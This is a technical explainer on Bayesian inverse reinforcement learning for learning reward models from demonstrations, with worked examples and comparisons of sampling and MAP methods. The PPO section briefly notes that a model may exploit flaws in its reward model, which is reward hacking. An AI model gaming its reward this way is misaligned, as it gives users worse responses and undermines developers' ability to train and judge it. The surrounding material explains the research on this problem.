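# Inferring a reward distribution from demonstrations: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as reward modelling

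## Reward models, demonstrations and preference pairs

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for better responses. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to consult at every step of training. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits one reward function to their choices. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead takes examples of good behaviour, with no worse examples marked for comparison, and infers a probability distribution over the reward functions that could account for them. The idea is older than large language models. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's recorded actions to derive such a distribution.

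### What a reward model is for

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model in a way that requires only that its scores rank responses to the same prompt correctly. The scores need not be comparable across prompts. Developers often build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, removing its last layer and attaching a small component that outputs a single number, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Mathematics and programming tasks may not need a learned reward, because a checker can compare the answer with a known solution or run test cases, but no such checker exists for tact or helpfulness. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a reasoning model trained on these checks.

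The easiest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. The language model is not changed. A larger N raises the expected score but requires more compute.

Researchers measure how far this selection shifts the output with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that this distribution gives a response and the probability that a second distribution gives it. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and swapping them generally changes the number. For best-of-N, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the formula

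KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with the natural logarithm. One sample gives zero, 16 samples give about 1.8, and it takes 405 samples to reach 5. Each further unit of divergence costs nearly three times as many samples, so selection alone is an expensive way to move far from the original model.

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead. The best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training program then raises the probability of tokens (words or fragments of words) that led to a better score than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to a worse one. To keep each update small, PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so raising a favoured token's probability beyond that range doesn't improve the training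 objective any further. Developers usually also add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the model may drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model and are no better for the user.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined these parts to make OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to label the data. About 13,000 prompts had demonstrations of the desired answer, 33,000 had rankings of several model outputs, and another 31,000 had no human label and were used for PPO. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

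Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the response that best-of-N selects nor the exact gradient that reinforcement learning follows. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) explains why the gradient stays the same, although this can fail when an implementation clips the probability ratios. This is relevant to the dispute over whether to learn the reward of a single response or only the difference in reward between two, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning, at least, depend mostly on the difference.

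### Text generation as a decision process

Inverse reinforcement learning was developed for agents that act step by step, so its terms need to be defined for text generation. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the example "The color of the sky is blue", where the prompt is "The color of the sky". The state is the whole text so far, and the action is the next token. When the model picks "is", the new state is the old text with "is" appended. This transition is deterministic, whereas a robot's motor command may not have its intended effect. Generation stops at a special end-of-sequence token, after which there is no further reward.

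The state has to be the whole text because, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, the last token alone carries too little information. Given only the token "sky", nobody could tell whether a colour or a weather forecast should follow. Using the whole text makes the problem very large. An Atari game has about ten actions, whereas the language model Llama 3 selects each token from a vocabulary of 128,000, so each added token multiplies the number of possible texts by that figure.

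A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a full response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "blue" a probability of 0.6, it continues with "is blue" 54 per cent of the time.

The process still needs a reward. In the common set-up, which Han and Hu describe, every token receives zero except the end-of-sequence token, which receives the score of the complete response. A discount factor γ (gamma), between zero and one, sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300 when γ = 1, and any lower value favours shorter answers.

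The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Suppose the policy is certain to write "is", then "blue", then the end-of-sequence token. Only the end-of-sequence token earns a reward, which is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The end-of-sequence token has a Q-value of 1, "blue" has 0.9 because it comes one step earlier, and "is" has 0.81.

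The same arithmetic works backwards. If s' and a' are the next state and the next action, the one-step reward that a set of Q-values entails is

implied reward = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s', a').

For "is" this gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, and for "blue" 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, the rewards assumed at the start. Lowering the Q-value of "blue" to 0.5, with the others unchanged, changes the implied reward of "is" to 0.36 and that of "blue" to −0.4. Different Q-values therefore imply different rewards, and here some of the reward arrives mid-sentence. When the policy is uncertain about the next action, the subtraction uses the average Q-value over possible next actions, and a single recorded next token gives only one sample of that average. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, refer to the implied reward of a policy; Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated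 Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, call the same difference the temporal-difference (TD) error.

This subtraction matters because it recovers a reward from Q-values in one line of arithmetic, whereas computing the best policy's Q-values from a reward takes a full run of reinforcement learning. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) designed their method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to avoid that run. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) proved in *From r to Q* that, under mild assumptions, each reward function over tokens, combined with the usual KL penalty, matches exactly one set of optimal Q-values. One can therefore read the raw scores a language model computes for each next token as Q-values for some reward, though perhaps an erratic one.

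*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole response as a single action instead of working token by token. This avoids having to divide credit among the tokens, but it also means the method cannot determine how much each token contributed to the reward. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard practice combines the two approaches, with developers learning the reward for whole responses and then optimising the policy one token at a time.

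### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of data with one prompt, in which a student asks how to answer a professor's e-mail about a late assignment. A demonstration consists of the prompt and one good answer, which advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely, explain it and name a new date. A preference pair consists of the same prompt and two answers. Here the polite answer is marked as chosen, and the answer marked as rejected advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

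The label on a preference pair records which of two responses was judged better, but not whether that response was good. A demonstration is a single response that someone competent thought worth giving, with no record of what it was better than.

Writing an ideal answer takes skill and time, while most people can pick the better of two answers. Liu and colleagues count this among the main reasons developers moved from demonstrations to comparisons. They also note that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is rarely one correct response that an expert could write. The standard model of preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula, converts the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same difference without a separate reward model.

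Li, Li and colleagues (2024) observed in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* that developers typically don't learn a reward from demonstrations, even though these also reflect what people want.

### Copying an expert and explaining one

The simplest use of demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the language model to make the demonstrated responses more probable, token by token. In robotics, the same procedure is called behavioural cloning. With enough data, it amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the expert's distribution of responses to the model's.

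The classic worry about copying demonstrations is that errors compound. One unusual token puts the model in a state that no demonstration covers, where another error is more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a bound under which the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the sequence length, but only linearly if the learner can also ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches on its own. It is less clear how much this matters for text. Zeng and colleagues report a newer analysis in which the guarantees for copying do not deteriorate over long sequences, provided that training minimises the loss exactly. Nobody can guarantee exact minimisation for a large neural network, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of the remaining error's effects.

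Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A policy that maximises the recovered reward should behave like the expert who gave the demonstrations, and the reward can also guide it in states the expert never visited. The reward is sometimes of interest in itself. Chan and van der Schaar, whose main example is clinical decision-making, want to know what doctors are aiming at as well as what they do.

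The trouble is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The Bayesian response is to keep all of them, each with a probability. Write R for a reward function and D for the data. Bayes' theorem gives

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D).

The prior p(R) is the probability of the reward function before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood p(D | R) is the probability that someone pursuing R would have produced these data. The denominator p(D) is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior is p(R | D).

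Suppose the e-mail example has just two candidate rewards, one for courtesy and one for brevity, each with a prior probability of one half. An expert who values courtesy would write the polite answer with probability 0.6, and an expert who values brevity would write it with probability 0.2. After one polite demonstration, the probability of the courtesy reward is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. A second polite demonstration, with the same likelihoods, raises it to 90 per cent. These updates depend on the two likelihoods, which this example simply assumes. A real method needs a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward, and most of the literature uses the Boltzmann likelihood.

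### Two independent choices

The data D in Bayes' theorem can be demonstrations or preference pairs; only the likelihood changes. With either kind of data, a developer can estimate the single reward function that fits best (a point estimate) or a distribution over reward functions. All four combinations have been tried.

| | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Point estimate** | Reward-learning Fine-Tune, by Li and colleagues | The InstructGPT reward model, by Ouyang and colleagues |
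| **Distribution over rewards** | AVRIL, by Chan and van der Schaar | The Alignment Auditor, by Bou and colleagues |

AVA, the method of Cai and colleagues, belongs in both columns because it has one version for each kind of data. The rows are also connected, since the mean of a distribution over rewards is a point estimate that can be used in PPO like any other reward model, as Bou and colleagues do. But the distribution can't be recovered from a point estimate alone, which contains no information about how many other rewards would have fitted the data equally well.

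## From demonstrations to a posterior over rewards

The courtesy-and-brevity example assumed how likely each kind of expert was to write the polite answer. Ramachandran and Amir instead calculated such likelihoods from the reward function, using a formula that most later Bayesian work on demonstrations has kept.

### The Boltzmann likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, and so does not take actions just to explore. They also assume that the expert's policy stays fixed, so the probability of an action depends only on the current state. The probability of a set of demonstrations is then the product of the probabilities of the individual actions.

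Each of these depends on the optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), which is the Q-value under the best policy for the reward function R. The Boltzmann likelihood of an action is

p(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)).

The sum runs over every action b available in the state, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. With β = 1, an action is about 2.7 times as probable as another whose Q-value is lower by one. The posterior is

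p(R | D) ∝ p(R) × ∏ p(a | s, R),

where the product runs over the demonstrated pairs (s, a) and ∝ means "proportional to".

Ramachandran and Amir include the denominator of the likelihood in a normalising constant, although it depends on the reward function R. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) writes the denominator out in full. Without it, a reward function could gain likelihood just by raising the Q-values of all actions, including those the expert did not choose.

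Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential form partly because it is easy to work with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a better reason. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available reward on average. Many distributions over choices would fit that description, and the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β.

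A recorded demonstration also depends on chance events in the environment, such as a robot's wheel slipping, so its full probability includes a transition probability p(s' | s, a) for every step. These transition probabilities are the same for every R, so they cancel between the numerator of Bayes' theorem and the denominator p(D), as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) show in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner still needs to know or estimate the transitions, because the Q-values depend on where actions lead. This is easy for text, where the transitions are deterministic.

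### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose an expert answers a prompt that has only three possible responses, A, B and C. We treat each response as a single action with nothing after it, so its Q-value is its reward. There are three candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of one third. Written as the rewards of A, B and C in that order, they are (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). We set β to 1.

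Under (2, 0, 0), the expert writes A with probability e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 7.39 / 9.39, or 0.787. Under (0, 2, 0) the probability is 1 / 9.39, or 0.107, and under (0, 0, 0) it is one third. Since the priors are equal, dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives the posterior. If the expert writes A a second time, each likelihood is squared before the division.

| Reward function | Likelihood of A | Posterior after one A | Posterior after two As |
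|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0): prefers A | 0.787 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| (0, 2, 0): prefers B | 0.107 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0, 0): indifferent | 0.333 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

A method that returns only the maximum-likelihood reward function would return (2, 0, 0) after one demonstration, two or two hundred. After one demonstration, it would discard the 27 per cent probability that the expert has no preference and wrote A by chance, and the 9 per cent probability that the expert prefers B and wrote A by mistake. It would also ignore the strength of the evidence. Under the posterior, the expected reward of A is 1.28 with a standard deviation of 0.96 after one demonstration, and 1.67 with a standard deviation of 0.74 after two.

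The loss is worse when demonstrations disagree. If the expert writes A once and B once, the best-fitting reward function is (0, 0, 0), but its posterior probability is only 40 per cent. The other two reward functions have 30 per cent each, so the expert probably has a preference, which the single best fit would hide.

More demonstrations reduce this kind of uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper that some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, because no demonstration can distinguish between certain reward functions.

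A developer who wants only the highest expected reward can use the mean of the posterior and ignore its spread. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss across the posterior. The result holds because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its value under the mean reward equals its average value across the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar want the spread for other purposes, such as avoiding risky actions in medicine and finding situations in which more demonstrations would help.

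The equal priors in the example are also a choice. If the indifferent reward function started at 80 per cent and the others at 10 per cent each, it would still have 75 per cent after one demonstration of A, and (2, 0, 0) would overtake it only after the third. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero, when most states probably have rewards close to zero. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. For example, whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure. This prior gave more accurate rewards than the uninformed ones.

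### How reliable the expert is

When β is zero, every action is equally probable whatever the reward, so the demonstrations carry no information and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability moves to the best action. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes the posterior in this limit. A reward function has zero posterior probability if the demonstrated choice is not the best one under it. If the choice is uniquely best, the reward function keeps its prior weight, and if the choice ties with others for best, that weight is divided by the number of tied choices.

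One demonstration of A would then give posterior probabilities of 0.75, 0 and 0.25 in the three-response example, and no later evidence could raise the probability of (0, 2, 0) above zero. A large finite β has nearly the same effect. If the expert prefers B but wrote A by mistake, the true reward function has a posterior probability of 9 per cent with β = 1, but only about 0.003 per cent with β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues proved that after a mistake like this, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

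Setting β too low does less harm than setting it too high. If the expert never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β, and a low value only leaves the posterior wider than necessary. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low β when there is no good estimate of it.

They also tested whether it helps to measure β. Their simulated people gave feedback in grid worlds, small maps of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time, and the researchers computed the posterior over 1,000 candidate rewards exactly. To estimate β, they first had each simulated person pursue rewards that the learner already knew. When people made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much better results than the usual default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. It is harder to see how to run this calibration for an expert who writes answers for a language model, because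 it requires a known reward, and nobody can write one down for a quality like tact.

In the same experiments, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low values of β and less informative at high values. This held even when people were equally reliable at both tasks. The case for learning from demonstrations is therefore stronger when the demonstrators are good.

### Sampling with PolicyWalk

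With three candidates, the denominator p(D) is a sum of three terms. Ramachandran and Amir allow every state its own reward. With 100 states and ten possible values for each, there would be 10^100 candidates, far too many to add up. They therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that walk randomly through the candidates and, in the long run, visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, so p(D) cancels.

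Their sampler, PolicyWalk, works as follows.

1. Pick a random reward function on a grid, where the possible rewards for each state are a distance δ apart. Find its optimal policy by policy iteration, which calculates the value of each state under the current policy, switches each state to the action that now looks best, and repeats until no switch helps.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid, for example by raising the reward of one state by δ.
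3. Calculate the Q-values of the old policy under the proposed reward, which only requires solving linear equations. If some state now has a better action than the one the policy takes, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy.
4. Compare the posterior densities of the proposed and current reward functions. If the proposed one is higher, move there. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old.
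5. Record the current reward function, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

In the three-response example, after one demonstration of A, a walk at (2, 0, 0) would accept a move to (0, 0, 0) with probability 0.333 / 0.787, or 42 per cent, and a move to (0, 2, 0) with probability 14 per cent. It would always accept a move back to (2, 0, 0). If it proposed the other two candidates equally often, it would in the long run spend 64 per cent of its time at (2, 0, 0), which is the posterior probability in the table.

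Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. The mean of PolicyWalk's samples was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and the resulting policy lost less reward. In a problem with 16 states, the samples closely matched the distribution of true rewards that had led to the same behaviour.

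Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But if β stays the same, smaller rewards describe an expert who chooses more randomly, and raising β to compensate makes their bound grow exponentially with N.

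### Three limits

Chan and van der Schaar list three obstacles to using these samplers on modern problems. The samplers assume that rewards are linear in hand-made features and that the set of states is finite, and they have to solve a planning problem at every step.

PolicyWalk gives each state its own reward, so it does not need rewards to be linear, but it has as many unknowns as there are states. To keep the number of unknowns small, researchers typically wrote the reward as a weighted sum of a few hand-crafted features, as *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) explains. For written answers, the features might be length and politeness. A weighted sum of the two could reward short answers and polite answers, but it could not reward politeness only when the answer is short.

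The restriction to a finite number of states is less absolute, because one can divide a continuous space into cells. However, the guarantee on the number of steps does not cover infinite spaces, and it soon becomes too weak to be useful as the cells get smaller. The number of possible texts is finite if they have a maximum length, but Llama 3's vocabulary allows 16 billion texts of just two tokens.

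Chan and van der Schaar regard planning as the most important obstacle, because the sampler must compute optimal Q-values for every reward function it proposes. PolicyWalk reduces this work by reusing the old policy, which works well when policy iteration is fast. In larger problems, a neural network has to learn the Q-values. Training one to play an Atari game can take hours, and the sampler may need thousands of training runs, so 2,000 runs at four hours each would take eleven months.

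PolicyWalk's computing time rises steeply with the number of states, even in small problems. In their 2024 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues collected a million PolicyWalk samples for a grid of just nine squares, because neighbouring samples are so alike that many of them contain little more information than one. Generating the equivalent of one independent sample took 0.86 seconds with nine states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144. At the last rate, 1,000 independent samples would take almost three days. Their alternative sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and calculates the rewards from them, which avoids the planning problem. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used PolicyWalk for a small environment with structured rewards, but switched to ValueWalk for one where every state had its own random reward.

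### Early attempts to get past the limits

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, wrote that the original algorithm's inefficiencies "prohibit its use for even moderate problem sizes". They concentrated the inference on states similar to those the expert had visited. The algorithm then converged much faster without reducing the quality of the solution, though their method still relied on sampling.

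To reduce planning time, Choi and Kim replaced sampling with a search for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the single reward function with the highest posterior density. The search starts from one reward function and repeatedly moves in the direction in which the posterior rises fastest, which takes far fewer steps than a random walk. It also stores each optimal policy with the region of reward functions for which that policy stays optimal, and plans again only when it reaches a reward function outside every stored region. The storage alone made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

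Choi and Kim considered the MAP reward better than the posterior mean, as well as easier to compute. They describe five states in a row, with a reward of 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 in between. One action usually moves right, and the other always returns to the left end. The best policy is to keep moving right, and the demonstrations show the expert doing so in every state. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy under the posterior mean stays at the left end once there, while the MAP reward gives the expert's policy. The mean fails because it averages over many reward functions that contradict the demonstrations, each with a small probability.

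Ramachandran and Amir had argued the opposite, that the mean represents the posterior better than its highest peak does, because the posterior usually has several separate peaks. Their theorem about the mean is compatible with Choi and Kim's example, since a policy can have the smallest expected loss across the posterior and still be wrong for the true reward. Choi and Kim's experiments don't establish which estimate is better. In larger grid worlds with the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP reward did better in all four comparisons for which they report both methods, mostly by small margins. With a uniform prior, it led to a better policy in three of the four, but its estimated feature weights were further from the true ones in all four. Even if the MAP estimate is better, the search for it returns no measure of uncertainty.

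*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, also 2011) removed the restriction to linear rewards. It uses a Gaussian process to model a state's reward as a function of the state's features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The method also learns how much each feature matters, so it can ignore irrelevant ones.

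Levine and colleagues tested their method on grids scattered with coloured objects. A square earned a positive reward if it was near objects of two particular colours, a negative reward if it was near only the first colour, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the two kinds of nearness can express this rule. With 16 or more example paths, the Gaussian process learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward, including on new grids, and it consistently did better than a linear method. But the program has to invert a matrix at every step, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of points used to represent the reward. The method also looks for the most likely reward values and ignores the remaining variance, so it too returns a single reward function.

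### Choosing one reward by maximum entropy

Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and another way to deal with this is to adopt a rule that selects one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied such a rule to taxi drivers' routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes, and their rule selects the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than matching those averages requires. This distribution gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and fitting it to the data determines one set of weights.

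If an expert wrote response A eight times and B and C once each, and each response had its own weight, this rule would set the reward of A about 2.1 above the other two. It would return the same rewards for 800 As, 100 Bs and 100 Cs, a data set a hundred times larger. Chan and van der Schaar object that rules of this kind may exclude the true reward because it lacks the property they select for. Choi and Kim showed that the maximum-entropy solution is the MAP reward for a uniform prior and Ziebart and colleagues' likelihood, so the method finds the peak of a posterior but does not describe the rest of it.

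The maximum-entropy likelihood also differs because it compares whole routes rather than single actions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two places. One road leads straight there, and another forks into two. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the direct route gets one half and the others get one quarter each. The models would differ in the same way on text generated token by token if one opening word led to a single good answer and another led to two. When the whole response counts as one action, the two formulas agree.

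On 7,403 held-out taxi trips around Pittsburgh, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the actual route on average, against 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action model. The road network had more than 300,000 states, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's largest test had 1,000. The result favours comparing whole routes, at least for driving, but it is not evidence against keeping a distribution over rewards, because both taxi models used a single set of weights.

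## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Two different reward functions can give every possible demonstration the same probability. No amount of data can then distinguish them, and the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their prior probabilities. A posterior can therefore remain wide after millions of demonstrations.

### A constant added to every response

In the three-response example, an expert with the reward function (2, 0, 0) writes A with probability 0.787. Adding 3 to every reward gives (5, 3, 3). With β = 1, this multiplies every exponential in the Boltzmann likelihood by e³. The factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the probability of A is still 0.787. Any other constant would cancel too, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Like preference pairs, demonstrations alone therefore contain no information about whether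 a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another.

Suppose the prior gives each of the three rewards an independent normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unlimited demonstrations would reveal the differences between the rewards exactly but nothing about their average, whose standard deviation would stay at 1/√3, or about 0.58. The standard deviation of each individual reward therefore cannot fall below 0.58 either. With 100 possible responses, this limit would drop to 0.1, but only because a prior that treats 100 rewards as independent already gives their average a standard deviation of 0.1 before any demonstrations are observed.

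Separate error bars for each Q-value would misrepresent this uncertainty, because the Q-values in a state can all be uncertain while the differences between them are well known. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method therefore models the correlations between Q-values as well as the spread of each one.

### Reward moved from one token to another

When a response consists of several actions, demonstrations also leave open which action earned the reward. The reason is a result that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to know which extra rewards a programmer can give a learning agent for making progress without changing the best policy. Their answer, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s' to

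R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s).

In the earlier example, now with no discount (γ = 1), the response "is", "blue", end-of-sequence receives a reward of 1 at the end. We assign a potential of 0 to the prompt, 0.6 to the text up to "is", 1 to the text up to "blue", and 0 to the finished text.

| Token | Old reward | Change | New reward | Old Q-value | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
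| "is" | 0 | 0.6 − 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| "blue" | 0 | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| End-of-sequence | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 1 in both cases, but the reward now arrives at the start of the response. To see what happens to the Q-values in general, add up the changes along any path from state s to the end. Each later state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the path arrives there, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, and γ discounts both terms equally. They cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so

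Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term is the same for every action in the state. Suppose the expert could also have written "green", which has a Q-value of 0. After shaping, "green" has a Q-value of −0.6 and "blue" has 0.4. The gap is still 1, so with β = 1 the expert is still 2.7 times as likely to write "blue". The same holds in every state, so no demonstration can distinguish the two sets of rewards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) notes that almost all policies in reinforcement learning, including the one that always takes the best action, depend only on such gaps.

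Adding 3 to the reward of every response is a special case of shaping, in which the prompt has a potential of −3 and every other state has a potential of zero.

The prior therefore determines the choice between (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.4, 0). A Gaussian prior centred on zero penalises the sum of the squared rewards. Counting only these three tokens, that sum is 1 for the first set of rewards, 0.52 for the second and 0.33 if each token gets a third, so the prior favours spreading the reward evenly. A Laplace prior penalises the sum of the absolute values, which is 1 in all three cases, so it does not distinguish between them. If a method assigns "blue" a reward of 0.4, the expert's text supports that figure no better than 0 or a third. A developer can remove this freedom by allowing only the end-of-sequence token to earn a reward. With no discount, this leaves one unknown constant per prompt.

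### What a second environment or discount adds

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. It assumes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to a Boltzmann policy with slightly different Q-values. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n unknowns, one per state. The paper proves that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function gives those values and produces the observed policy. A Q-value is the sum of an immediate reward and the value of what follows, and the policy doesn't determine how to divide it between the two.

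A second expert can help if both experts have the same reward but discount the future at different rates or act in environments with different transitions, because the division between present and future then affects them differently. Under a condition Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing", the two policies together determine the reward up to a single constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward in both, the data cannot rule that reward out. Cao and colleagues warn that even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

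This result is hard to apply to text. Appending a token works the same way for every writer, so there is no second environment. A second discount rate would require two experts who want the same thing but discount each token of delay at different, known rates. Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which one environment is enough, for tasks of fixed length whose rewards do not change over time. One condition is that there is a step at which the agent could be in any state. Text can't meet this condition, because a text of ten tokens can occur only at step ten.

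### When the ambiguity matters

The unknown part of the reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) examines when this holds. It proves that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering their average. In text generation, each token has only one outcome, so only shaping is left. Since shaping preserves the best policy, a reward learned from unlimited demonstrations is good enough for training a policy in the same setting. It is also good enough for best-of-N sampling, because shaping with the original discount changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount.

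Changing the discount can break this. Suppose the writer could also end the text at once for a reward of 0.9. Without discounting, the longer answer is better under both (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.4, 0), by 1 to 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the longer answer is worth only 0.81 under the first set of rewards, so ending at once is better. Under the second set it is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96, so the longer answer is still better. The two sets can also lead to different choices in a program that compares half-finished texts by the reward they have earned so far. For robots, a change of environment is the greater worry. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action, and the chances of those outcomes differ between training and use, the training data may provide no information about the rewards of the affected actions.

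They also found that perfect demonstrators are less informative than noisy ones. An expert who always writes A reveals only that A is best. A Boltzmann expert writes A about 7.4 times as often as B, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2, which is the difference between their rewards. But this calculation is right only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, and it needs enough data to measure the frequencies precisely.

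Adding other kinds of data to demonstrations helps less than one might hope, because most leave similar ambiguities about the reward. Skalse and colleagues identify one exception, which is noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour, including single steps and empty fragments. With unlimited data, these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. But when each step is a word, people probably could not make them reliably, since they would have to judge, for example, whether the word "is" is better than no word at all.

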